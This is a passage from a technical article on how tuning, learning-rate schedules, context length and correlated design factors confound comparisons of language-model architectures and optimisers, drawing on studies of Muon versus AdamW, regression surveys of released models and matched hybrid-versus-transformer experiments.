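The published models had 24 to 28 million parameters and the tuned ones 24 million. The LSTM improved by almost 11 points and the newer designs by 3 to 4, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the Recurrent Highway Network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. Such an imbalance is nearly unavoidable when developing a new model.

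### What remains of optimiser speed-ups

Papers on new optimisers usually report a speed-up over AdamW. To calculate it, researchers fit a curve of AdamW's final loss against the number of training tokens, then find how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimiser's loss:

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs / tokens the new optimiser used

A speed-up of 2× means the new optimiser needs half as many tokens, 1.4× means 29 percent fewer, and 1.1× means 9 percent fewer. These figures are very sensitive to small differences in loss. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, as some estimates suggest, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to about a 40 percent change in compute. Slightly poor settings for AdamW can therefore produce a large apparent speed-up.

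In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that papers had repeatedly compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 2×, and several had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

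Wen and colleagues then tuned 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where this search would have taken too much compute, they predicted good settings from the smaller runs. No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The best ones, which like Muon treat parameters as matrices, were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters.

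That last advantage didn't show up in benchmark scores. After 193 billion training tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.2 percent on ten benchmarks and the Muon model 67.0.

Giving every optimiser the same settings would have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and got a different ranking. At 720 million parameters, the best optimisers were AdEMAMix and MARS, both relatives of AdamW, and Muon ranked below them. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning at the smallest model size, with batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million, and larger batches suit Muon better. Default settings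 also affected the results. In an earlier study that used a popular codebase's defaults, SOAP, another matrix-based optimiser, had beaten AdamW, but AdamW did better than SOAP with stronger weight decay, a lower final learning rate and one extra loss term removed.

### Larger models and the settings that transfer to them

It is also unclear whether the advantage of matrix-based optimisers shrinks as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the reported decline occurs because researchers scale the settings incorrectly. They derived rules for scaling the learning rate and weight decay with a model's width and depth. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly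 disappeared when they used incorrect scaling rules.

In a follow-up from the Stanford group, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10 percent faster than AdamW, while the modified version was 20 to 30 percent faster. In an 8-billion-parameter comparison, the modified version also ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

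The largest comparison with benchmark scores comes from NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a hybrid model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token, on 3 trillion tokens with each optimiser. The table shows the results at equal batch size:

| Benchmark | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 |
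| Coding (average of 4) | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics (average of 2) | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| Common sense (average of 4) | 81.9 | 82.4 |

Muon's lead ranged from nothing to almost 4 points. Part of its lead in mathematics comes from the 500 questions of MATH-500, where it scored 4 points higher. The standard error of that difference is nearly 3 points, assuming the two results are independent. Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's instead of tuning the learning rate separately for Muon. Qiu and colleagues consider this shortcut incorrect, so a properly tuned Muon might have done better. In a second comparison, on a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon's batches were twice as large as AdamW's. Muon led by 4.5 points in coding and trailed by 3.3 in mathematics, but the difference in batch size may be partly responsible.

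Khona and colleagues also found that the short convolution layers in their hybrid models trained better with AdamW than with Muon. A developer who switches a whole hybrid model to Muon may therefore make the architecture look worse than it is.

Speed-ups measured in tokens ignore the time each step takes. In tests by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon did better on language when optimisers were compared at equal data, but worse at equal training time, because its calculations took more than half of that time. This overhead is much smaller in large models with efficient software.

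Post-training is the other complication. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them on four datasets. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but after enough pretraining, the AdamW models learned the new task better for the same amount of forgetting. On a mathematics dataset, this reversal came at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. Developers usually train released models on far more than 10 tokens per parameter, so Muon's advantage in base models may not last through post-training. However, Li and colleagues measured losses rather than benchmark scores, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at the model sizes people use.

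### Architecture changes under a shared recipe

Tuning every design separately takes a lot of compute, so large surveys of architecture changes usually train them all with the same settings. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer this way, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Many brought no improvement.

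Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The baseline's score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three random seeds. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that two changes were significantly better than the baseline, five were worse, and twelve were indistinguishable from it.

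Softpick, the better of the two, sets small attention weights to exactly zero and raised the average by only 0.9 points. Even that gain is less certain than it looks, because the significance test used a standard deviation from just three runs. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with three baseline runs gave p = 0.005, which would not be significant after the same correction for 19 tests. The other successful change, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

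Training loss poorly predicted some of the failures. Replacing the usual attention weighting with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points.

A shared recipe prevents researchers from favouring their own design, but it can favour the baseline. Zhao and colleagues used the same AdamW settings for all the models, so a design that needs a lower learning rate would look worse than it is. HybridNorm might have trained successfully at 3 billion parameters with different settings. Results like these show that a change is not a drop-in improvement, which is what most developers want to know, but they don't show that it has no value when tuned. As a compromise, Allen-Zhu's comparison trained each design at its two or three best learning rates.

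### Why unfinished checkpoints score too low

The learning-rate schedule confounds comparisons that use checkpoints from partway through training. While the learning rate is high, noise in each batch keeps the parameters moving around good values without settling. As the rate falls, they settle and the loss drops. A checkpoint from before the decay therefore scores lower than a model that finished its schedule after the same number of tokens.

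Suppose an evaluator wants to remove model B's advantage in compute from the earlier example. A finished training after 2 trillion tokens, and B's developer released a checkpoint at 2 trillion out of 6 trillion. If both used a cosine schedule that ends at 1 percent of the peak rate, and we ignore the warm-up, the rate after a fraction p of the run is:

rate / peak = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 + cos πp) / 2

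For A, p is 1 and the rate is 1 percent of its peak. For B's checkpoint, p is 1/3 and the rate is still 75 percent of its peak. Both have seen the same number of tokens, but the comparison is biased against B.

Learning-rate decay can also reverse the ranking of optimisers. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross several times during the decay, and they recommend comparing only final checkpoints. Their group's modified Muon started slightly behind the ordinary version and overtook it as the learning rate fell.

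If the developer released the data and the optimiser's internal state, the evaluator can continue training from B's checkpoint for a short time while lowering the learning rate to nearly zero. This takes much less compute than a new run. The text used for this should resemble the earlier training data, because switching to mid-training data would add another confound.

Even for finished models, developers may have stopped decaying the learning rate too early. Many stop at 10 percent of the peak rate, but Semenov and colleagues got clearly lower losses by decaying to 1 percent or less. They also found that cosine schedules worked best with AdamW, and warmup-stable-decay schedules with Muon.

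### Three ways context length affects a score

In pretraining, developers cut the text into sequences of a fixed length. A budget of 100 billion tokens gives about 24 million sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 6 million of 16,384. If the number of sequences per batch is fixed, training on the longer sequences involves a quarter as many updates. If the number of tokens per batch is fixed instead, the number of updates stays the same, but each batch draws on fewer separate stretches of text. Longer sequences also increase the compute used by the attention layers, which the 6ND formula leaves out.

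Even careful comparisons can train different architectures at different context lengths. Allen-Zhu trained the transformers on sequences of 4,096 tokens, but used 16,384 for the linear models with 1.3 billion parameters and 12,288 for those with 3 billion. The total number of tokens was the same, but the linear models had smaller batches and took two to three times as many steps. Allen-Zhu thinks these differences favour the linear models. Short sequences can also hide an architecture's strengths. Zhao and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so their experiment could not show the benefit of a change that helps only over longer distances.

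Many developers extend a model's context length in a later stage of training. This can also change scores on short questions, as it did for Olmo 3 7B in mathematics, so evaluators should avoid comparing one model before its extension with another after its extension.

The third effect occurs during testing. If a prompt is longer than the model's context window, the harness has to cut it or skip the question. Suppose a prompt has 25 worked examples of 180 tokens each, followed by a question. The prompt is more than 4,500 tokens long, so a model with a window of 4,096 loses several examples, or the question if the harness cuts from the end. Evaluators should report how many prompts they cut for each model and how many answers reached the limit.

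### Advertised and usable context

A model may fail to use information reliably in inputs much shorter than its advertised context window. Allen-Zhu tested this by stating a person's birth year within a passage of background text and asking for it. With only 500 tokens of background, every linear model, including the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, did worse than the transformers of the same size. The same linear models matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, whose questions are mostly short and test knowledge.

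To find a model's usable length, an evaluator can give it the same kind of task at increasing lengths and note where accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. Benchmarks such as RULER generate retrieval and tracking tasks for this purpose. The choice of threshold can decide which model looks better, as in this invented example:

| Input length (tokens) | Model with a 32,000-token window | Model with a 128,000-token window |
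| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 95 | 97 |
| 16,000 | 92 | 90 |
| 32,000 | 88 | 82 |
| 64,000 | Too long | 77 |
| 128,000 | Too long | 55 |

With an accuracy threshold of 85 percent, the usable length is 32,000 tokens for the model with the smaller window and 16,000 for the model with the larger window. Lowering the threshold to 75 percent raises the latter to 64,000. Publishing accuracy at every length avoids this dependence on the threshold. The task also matters, because finding one stated fact is easier than combining several. In Allen-Zhu's tests, no model reliably answered a question that required linking two facts, even when the text was only a few sentences long.

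### What to look for in a model report

A report that attributes a better score to a new architecture should state:

- the optimiser used for each type of layer, with its peak learning rate, weight decay and batch size
- the learning-rate schedule, and whether the compared checkpoints had finished it
- how many settings the developers tried for the new model and for the baseline, and whether the best learning rate was inside the range they searched or at its edge
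- the sequence length at each stage of training
- how many prompts or answers exceeded the context window, and the longest input on which the developers tested the model

When the optimiser is known but the tuning isn't, published speed-ups give a rough estimate of the possible effect on scores. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, as assumed before, a 1.1× speed-up adds 0.6 points (15 × log₁₀ 1.1) and a 1.4× speed-up adds 2.2. Neither would explain B's six-point lead over A. Poor tuning can matter more than the choice between two good optimisers. A badly chosen learning rate that doubles the compute A needs would lower its score by 4.5 points, which is most of the gap.

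If a report doesn't describe the tuning, readers can reasonably assume that the developers put more effort into tuning their own model than the baseline. A small lead for the new model is then weak evidence that its architecture is better. A win for the baseline is more informative, because it probably came despite less tuning.

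## Estimating separate effects from published models

Developers' reports rarely give enough detail to correct for every difference between two models. Researchers can instead gather many released models, record their properties and fit a statistical model that estimates how much each property adds to the score. This needs no new training, and public leaderboards often have the scores already. The drawback is that developers chose which properties to combine, and some combinations may not exist.

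### A regression for benchmark scores

For a collection of transformers and hybrids, a simple regression might be:

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(C / 10²²) + β₂M + β₃T + β₄H + ε

- C is training compute in operations, so β₁ is the number of points that ten times the compute adds.
- M is the percentage of mathematics in the training data, and β₂ is the gain from one more percentage point.
- T is 1 for models with a new tokenizer and 0 for models with an old one. β₃ is the difference between the two.
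- H is 1 for hybrids and 0 for transformers, so β₄ is the estimated effect of the architecture.
- β₀ is the expected score of a transformer with the old tokenizer, no mathematics in its data and 10²² operations of compute.
- ε is everything else, including chance.

β₄ compares hybrids with transformers that have the same compute, share of mathematics and tokenizer. It isn't adjusted for anything missing from the equation. If the developers of hybrids also tend to do better post-training, β₄ includes the benefit of that. The study of 56 models and test practice used a similar equation, with the model's date in place of its architecture.

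A variable can also cover more than its name suggests. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fitted regressions to results from 19 open models. Training regime alone explained 86 percent of the variation in task success, and model size only 9 percent. But the base models had to answer with a single token, while the other models wrote out some reasoning. The effect of training regime therefore includes the effect of reasoning before answering.

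### When two factors always occur together

Suppose an evaluator has four invented models with the same share of mathematics in their data:

| Model | Architecture | Tokenizer | Compute | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Transformer | Old | 10²² | 50 |
| 2 | Transformer | Old | 10²³ | 65 |
| 3 | Hybrid | New | 10²² | 56 |
| 4 | Hybrid | New | 10²³ | 71 |

Ten times the compute adds 15 points for both architectures, so β₁ is 15. At equal compute, the hybrids lead by 6 points. But T and H have the same value in every row, so we can only estimate the sum, β₃ + β₄ = 6. Any split of those 6 points fits equally well. Adding more models with the same two combinations of T and H wouldn't separate the two effects.

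Statistical software often handles this by dropping one of the two variables. If it drops the tokenizer, or if the evaluator never recorded the tokenizers, the output shows an architecture effect of 6 points and a perfect fit.

A hybrid with the old tokenizer would separate the two effects. Suppose model 5 is such a hybrid, with 10²² operations of compute and a score of 52. It differs from model 1 only in architecture, so β₄ is 2, and from model 3 only in tokenizer, so β₃ is 4.

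The split now depends entirely on model 5. If a lucky training run had raised its score to 55, the estimates would be 5 points for the architecture and 1 for the tokenizer. The calculation also assumes that the new tokenizer helps both architectures equally. To check that, the evaluator would also need a transformer with the new tokenizer.

In real collections of models, factors are usually correlated, but not perfectly. In a regression with only two factors, whose correlation is r, the standard error of each effect is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the factors were uncorrelated. At r = 0.8 it is 1.67 times as large, and the evaluator needs almost three times as many models for the same precision.

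In their multilingual maths study, Enevoldsen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a language's structural distance from English and the number of tokens its text requires. To address this, they measured how many tokens each model needs relative to other models in the same language. Their estimate of the effect of distance still includes any effect of longer token sequences, and they warn readers to interpret it with care.

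*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) had a similar problem with families and tokenizers. Vera Zúñiga gave each model the same token twice, recorded which token it predicted next, and compared these predictions between models. Of the first 12 models, 11 used a GPT-NeoX or GPT-2 vocabulary, so Vera Zúñiga couldn't tell whether similar predictions came from a shared family or a shared tokenizer. The collection was then expanded to 19 models with seven groups of tokenizers. Sharing a family raised agreement by 20 percentage points and sharing a tokenizer by 12. Vera Zúñiga says the larger collection reduces the confound but doesn't remove it.

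The larger collection added little evidence for the study's finding that recurrent architectures resemble each other. All seven new models were transformers, so the finding is still based on four recurrent models from two families. A hybrid would have been the most informative addition, but the one Vera Zúñiga chose failed to load.

### Models from one family are not independent

Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B have the same tokenizer and developer, and were trained on similar data. If that data suits a benchmark, all three will score higher than a regression predicts. Counting them as three independent observations makes the results look more precise than they are.

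For a factor that is the same throughout each family, such as the tokenizer, a rough formula gives the number of independent models that the collection is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per family and ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the scores within a family. With 77 models in 21 families and a ρ of 0.8, the collection provides about as much information as 25 independent models.

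Clustered standard errors account for this by allowing the unexplained parts to be correlated within each family. They leave the coefficients unchanged but usually widen the intervals around them. They are unreliable when there are only a few families, which is likely in any comparison involving hybrids.

Fixed family effects give each family its own intercept, so the regression compares models only with others in the same family. This removes the effects of everything the whole family shares, even if nobody recorded it. But a family's models usually share an architecture too, and only a family that contains both transformers and hybrids can contribute to the estimate of β₄.

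A regression with random family effects treats each family's advantage as a draw from a normal distribution, so it can use comparisons between families as well as within them. The estimated effect of architecture is biased if a family's advantage is correlated with its architecture, for instance because the most skilled teams build the hybrids.

Enevoldsen and colleagues used random effects for families and for individual models. They chose their models as a grid of families and sizes, which suits a study of model size because comparing sizes within a family holds the architecture, tokenizer and data mixture roughly fixed. They estimate that a 32-billion-parameter model performs in Marathi like a 10-billion-parameter model in English.

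The grid can't separate the effects of factors that vary only between families. Olmo 2, whose pretraining data is about 90 percent English, scored an average of 42 points higher in English than in other languages. The gap was 7 points for EuroLLM, whose pretraining data is 50 percent English. Enevoldsen and colleagues don't attribute this difference to the data, because the families also differ in post-training and age.

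A regression that is accurate on average can also be badly wrong for one model. Their regression predicted a model's accuracy in a language left out of the fit to within 6 points on average, but Apertus 70B scored 23 percent in English when the regression implied 75 percent.

### Large surveys of released models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. They first looked for weighted averages of these scores that capture most of the differences between models. One average, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three together explained about 97 percent.

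They then related capability to compute, with a separate line for each family f:

capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

The slope θ_f is how quickly the family improves with compute, and ν_f is its starting level. The lines fitted well, with R² above 0.9, though this is less impressive when a family has only three or four models. The equation can also convert a model's performance into the compute another family would need to match it. If a model trained with 10²² operations performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³, its recipe and architecture together are ten times as efficient as Llama 2's.

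θ_f and ν_f combine the effects of the architecture, tokenizer, data and tuning, so Ruan and colleagues can show that families differ in efficiency but not why. They suspect the data in some cases, such as Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text and were far more efficient than the others. However, the efficiency estimate leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

These statistical models were built mainly for prediction, which doesn't require knowing what caused the capabilities. One was fitted to 47 weaker language models and used their benchmark-based capabilities to predict how 30 stronger ones would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. It was much more accurate than predictions from compute.

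In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) surveyed the architecture and training data of 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Many developers hadn't published what their data contained, so the team also generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and classified them. Where the training data were known, the share of web-like text in these samples correlated with the share in the training data at 0.92.

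Liu and colleagues then trained a predictor made of many decision trees, which can capture interactions that a simple regression misses. The table shows its average error in percentage points on models that weren't in its training data. HumanEval tests programming, and Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Always guessing the median | Size and token count only | With design choices added |
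| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Size and token count account for most of the predictive accuracy, and adding the design choices reduces the remaining error by 11 to 28 percent on these benchmarks. The share of code in the data was one of the most useful additions. Models with more than 20 to 25 percent code did better on HumanEval but worse on several language benchmarks. Architectural details that don't affect the model's size, such as the type of normalisation, had minor effects.

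That last result comes from 92 models, all dense transformers, so it can't show whether hybrids or mixture-of-experts models are better. The parameter counts also differed by a factor of 10,000, which would make almost any architectural detail look unimportant by comparison.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether noisy results had exaggerated the effects of architecture. After a standard correction for this publication bias, grouped-query attention had the largest remaining effect, at about 3.4 points. This is surprising because developers adopt it mainly to save memory, not to raise scores. A likely explanation is that grouped-query attention is common in newer models, which also tend to have better data and more training on test-like questions. The researchers acknowledge that trends in architecture and data change over time.

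To test their findings about data, they trained 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. The results mostly agreed with the survey, except that one measure of truthfulness didn't worsen steadily as the share of web text rose. They ran no such test for architecture.

### Treating the base model as a confounder

Leaderboards also contain thousands of fine-tuned models, many of which started from the same few base models. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) used the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They identified the base model for 3,360 of them.

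A strong base model raises its descendants' scores on most benchmarks at once. Two abilities can therefore appear related across the whole leaderboard even if improving one does nothing for the other. Jin and colleagues avoid this by analysing the descendants of each base model separately. They assume that benchmark scores are mixtures of a few hidden abilities and that the mixing is the same for every base model, but that the strength of the links between abilities can vary. Differences in the score patterns between base models then provide evidence about which abilities affect which.

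For over 1,500 models built on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found three abilities in a chain. General problem-solving affects instruction following, which affects advanced mathematics. To test the second link, they fine-tuned models on instruction-following data and measured accuracy on hard maths problems:

| Base model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | 28 |
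| Qwen2.5 14B | 29 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 | 12 |

The test supports the link for Qwen but not for Llama 3 8B. Gemma wasn't one of the four base models in the analysis. The team also left out Qwen2 7B because the remaining four fitted the theory better, which makes the good fit less convincing. In a blog post about the paper, Jin and colleagues report that adding two more base models changed the meaning of the first ability, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

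This method can't compare the effects of architecture and data, because a base model's name stands for its architecture, tokenizer, data and compute together. Controlling for the base model removes the effects of all four, which is useful for studying post-training. The results suggest that some gains on maths benchmarks come from following instructions better.

### An observational estimate beside an experiment

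Research on algorithmic progress offers a chance to compare a regression with experiments on the same question. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, such a regression is:

ln(loss) = a − b ln(compute) − g × year

The ratio g/b converts a year of progress into compute. If g/b is 1, models from one year later need about 2.7 times less compute to reach the same loss (e¹ ≈ 2.7). Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall about 340-fold at the slow end of that interval and about 100-million-fold at the fast end.

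The estimate can also be biased. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers may choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithm is. If they give the best algorithms the largest runs, the regression attributes some of the algorithm's gain to compute. The same can happen with architectures, since a developer is more likely to scale up and release a hybrid that did well in small trials.

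The estimate also depends on the method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits a line through only the most compute-efficient models at each date. By this method, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 3 per year in the earlier study. Part of the difference comes from the later period and from including post-training.

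To find the sources of algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap.

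The advantage of transformers over LSTMs also grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 compute levels and combined it with the other gains:

| Source | Reduction in compute |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
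| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Gundlach and colleagues put the corresponding total from Ho and colleagues at 22,000×, or 6.5 times as much. Better data and tokenizers might explain most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tested neither, but they cite published estimates of up to 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers, or about 5× together.

However, the experimental total isn't a firm check on the regression. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and small changes in the trend have large effects when it is extrapolated so far. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930×. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

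An architecture's advantage may vary with compute, but in the regression at the start of this section, β₄ is constant. If hybrids help more in larger models, β₄ is an average that depends on which models are in the collection. Adding a term β₅H × log₁₀(C / 10²²) allows the advantage to vary, provided that both architectures cover a wide enough range of compute. Architecture can matter far more in this history than in the survey by Liu and colleagues without contradicting it, since their survey contained only transformers.

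### What a causal reading assumes

To read β₄ as the effect of switching from a transformer to a hybrid, an evaluator has to make several assumptions. Some of them can be tested with the same data:

| Assumption | Test |
| --- | --- |
| No unrecorded factor affects the score and differs between the architectures | Add release date and developer, and see whether β₄ changes |
| Both architectures occur with each tokenizer and at similar compute | Count the models in each combination before fitting |
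| The effect is the same at every scale | Add the term with β₅, or fit small and large models separately |
| No single family produces the result | Refit the regression with each family left out in turn |
| The released models are typical of what each architecture can do | Check for publication bias, though this can't reveal models that nobody released |

The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because no test can rule out every unrecorded factor. An evaluator can still calculate how large a difference in such a factor would explain the whole effect. In a linear regression, the bias in β₄ is the factor's effect on the score multiplied by how much more of it the hybrids have than other models with the same recorded values. Suppose β₄ is 5 points and nobody recorded the share of mathematics in the training data. If each percentage point of mathematics adds 0.4 points to the score, the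 hybrids would need 12.5 percentage points more of it to explain the whole effect. The evaluator can judge whether that is plausible from what the developers have said about their data.

Adding controls doesn't always help. For example, hybrids can train on more text because their layers run faster, and controlling for the number of tokens removes any benefit of that extra text from β₄.

A stronger test is to predict the result of an experiment. If the regression estimates a 5-point advantage for hybrids, two models trained to differ only in architecture should show a gap of about 5 points at a similar scale. If repeated runs show a gap of only 1 point, the rest of the estimated advantage probably comes from something other than architecture.

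## Training matched models to isolate the architecture

Researchers test an estimated effect of architecture directly by training models that differ only in architecture. For models A and B, the most informative new model would be a transformer trained with B's recipe, including its data, tokenizer, token count, optimiser and post-training. If that transformer scored 65, the hybrid layers would account for about 1 point of B's score of 66, and most of B's lead over A would come from the recipe.

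*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) reports an early large experiment of this kind, run by NVIDIA. It compared transformers, models built from recurrent Mamba layers, and hybrids of the two. The models had 8 billion parameters and trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models were weak at looking up numbers in a phone book included in the prompt, and adding attention layers helped.

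Two recent projects tested newer layers. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Li and colleagues trained a hybrid counterpart to Olmo 3 7B. Allen-Zhu compared transformers with three kinds of linear model in 64 training runs.

### Attention layers and fixed-memory layers

In an attention layer, each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. It must store a key and a value for every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Sliding-window attention limits this growth by using only a fixed number of recent tokens.

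Linear-attention and other modern recurrent layers keep a matrix S of fixed size instead. Gated linear attention (GLA) updates it for each token t like this:

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ

The factors in α_t fade the old memory, and the second term stores the new value v under its key k. The layer reads the memory by multiplying S by the query. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) adds the "delta rule", which looks up what the memory already holds for the key and writes only a correction:

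S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

Suppose the memory holds the value 3 for a key, and a new token stores the value 5 under the same key. With no fading and full write strength (α = β = 1), GLA returns 8 and GDN returns 5.

A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, which is one reason hybrids keep some attention layers.

### What to hold equal

Most researchers match the number of parameters, because it largely determines how much memory the weights take and how much compute each training token needs. But a GDN layer has more parameters than an attention layer of the same width. Before their main run, Merrill and colleagues tried several versions of the hybrid with different numbers of heads, the parallel units within each layer:

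| Model | Heads | Width | Parameters (billions) | Training speed (thousand tokens per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Hybrid | 32 | 4,096 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Hybrid | 31 | 3,968 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Hybrid | 30 | 3,840 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

None of these hybrids matches Olmo 3 in width, parameters and speed at once. The team chose the one with 30 heads, which is narrower than Olmo 3 but close to it in parameter count and speed. For a separate set of small models, they kept the width, layer count and head count equal and let the parameter counts differ.

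A GDN layer and a full attention layer can use equal memory during text generation at only one input length. A GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid always stores about 550,000 numbers. A full attention layer with 32 heads, each the size of Olmo 3's, stores 8,192 numbers per token, so it passes that total after 68 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, it stores 485 times as many numbers as the GDN layer.

Models that train at the same speed can still generate text at different speeds. Merrill and colleagues projected the GPU time needed to generate answers of up to 32,000 tokens for a reinforcement learning run. Olmo 3 would need about 73,800 GPU-hours, while the hybrid would need about 44,200, or 58,900 in a slower mode that avoids numerical errors.

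Allen-Zhu gave all models of a given size the same depth and width and nearly the same number of parameters, but the transformers and linear models divide those parameters differently. The 1.3-billion-parameter transformers have a third of each block's parameters in attention and the rest in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, while the linear models split theirs evenly.

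The linear models also had to be matched to each other. By default, Mamba-2 has twice as much recurrent memory per block as GLA, and GDN has one and a half times as much as GLA. Comparing the defaults would partly compare memory sizes, so Allen-Zhu gave all three the same amount, which required replacing half of Mamba-2's recurrent layers with feed-forward ones. Allen-Zhu also gave GLA and GDN a smaller output gate, which frees parameters for the rest of the layer, and calls the new versions GLA5 and GDN2. The results therefore apply to these variants and might not hold for the standard versions.

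The quantities to match depend on the purpose of the comparison. A developer with a fixed training budget should compare models at equal compute or training time, even if their parameter counts differ. A researcher who wants to know whether the delta rule helps should equalise parameters and recurrent memory, because any gain could otherwise come from extra memory.

### Tuning, scale and measurement

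Matched models still need settings that suit each of them, so Allen-Zhu trained each one at its two or three best learning rates. An 8-billion-parameter run takes about 40,000 GPU-hours, so Allen-Zhu used the extra runs to vary the learning rate instead of the random seed. Varying the rate shows whether a result holds in a second run and whether the best rate is at the edge of the range. As a check on the baseline, the plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one NVIDIA had trained on the same data with the same budget.

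The summary scores use each model's best result on each benchmark across all its runs. This slightly favours the linear models at 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, where they had three runs and the transformers had two.

Merrill and colleagues mostly kept Olmo 3's settings for their hybrid model, though its developers had chosen them for a transformer. That probably puts the hybrid at a disadvantage, but the team also gave it a few later improvements.

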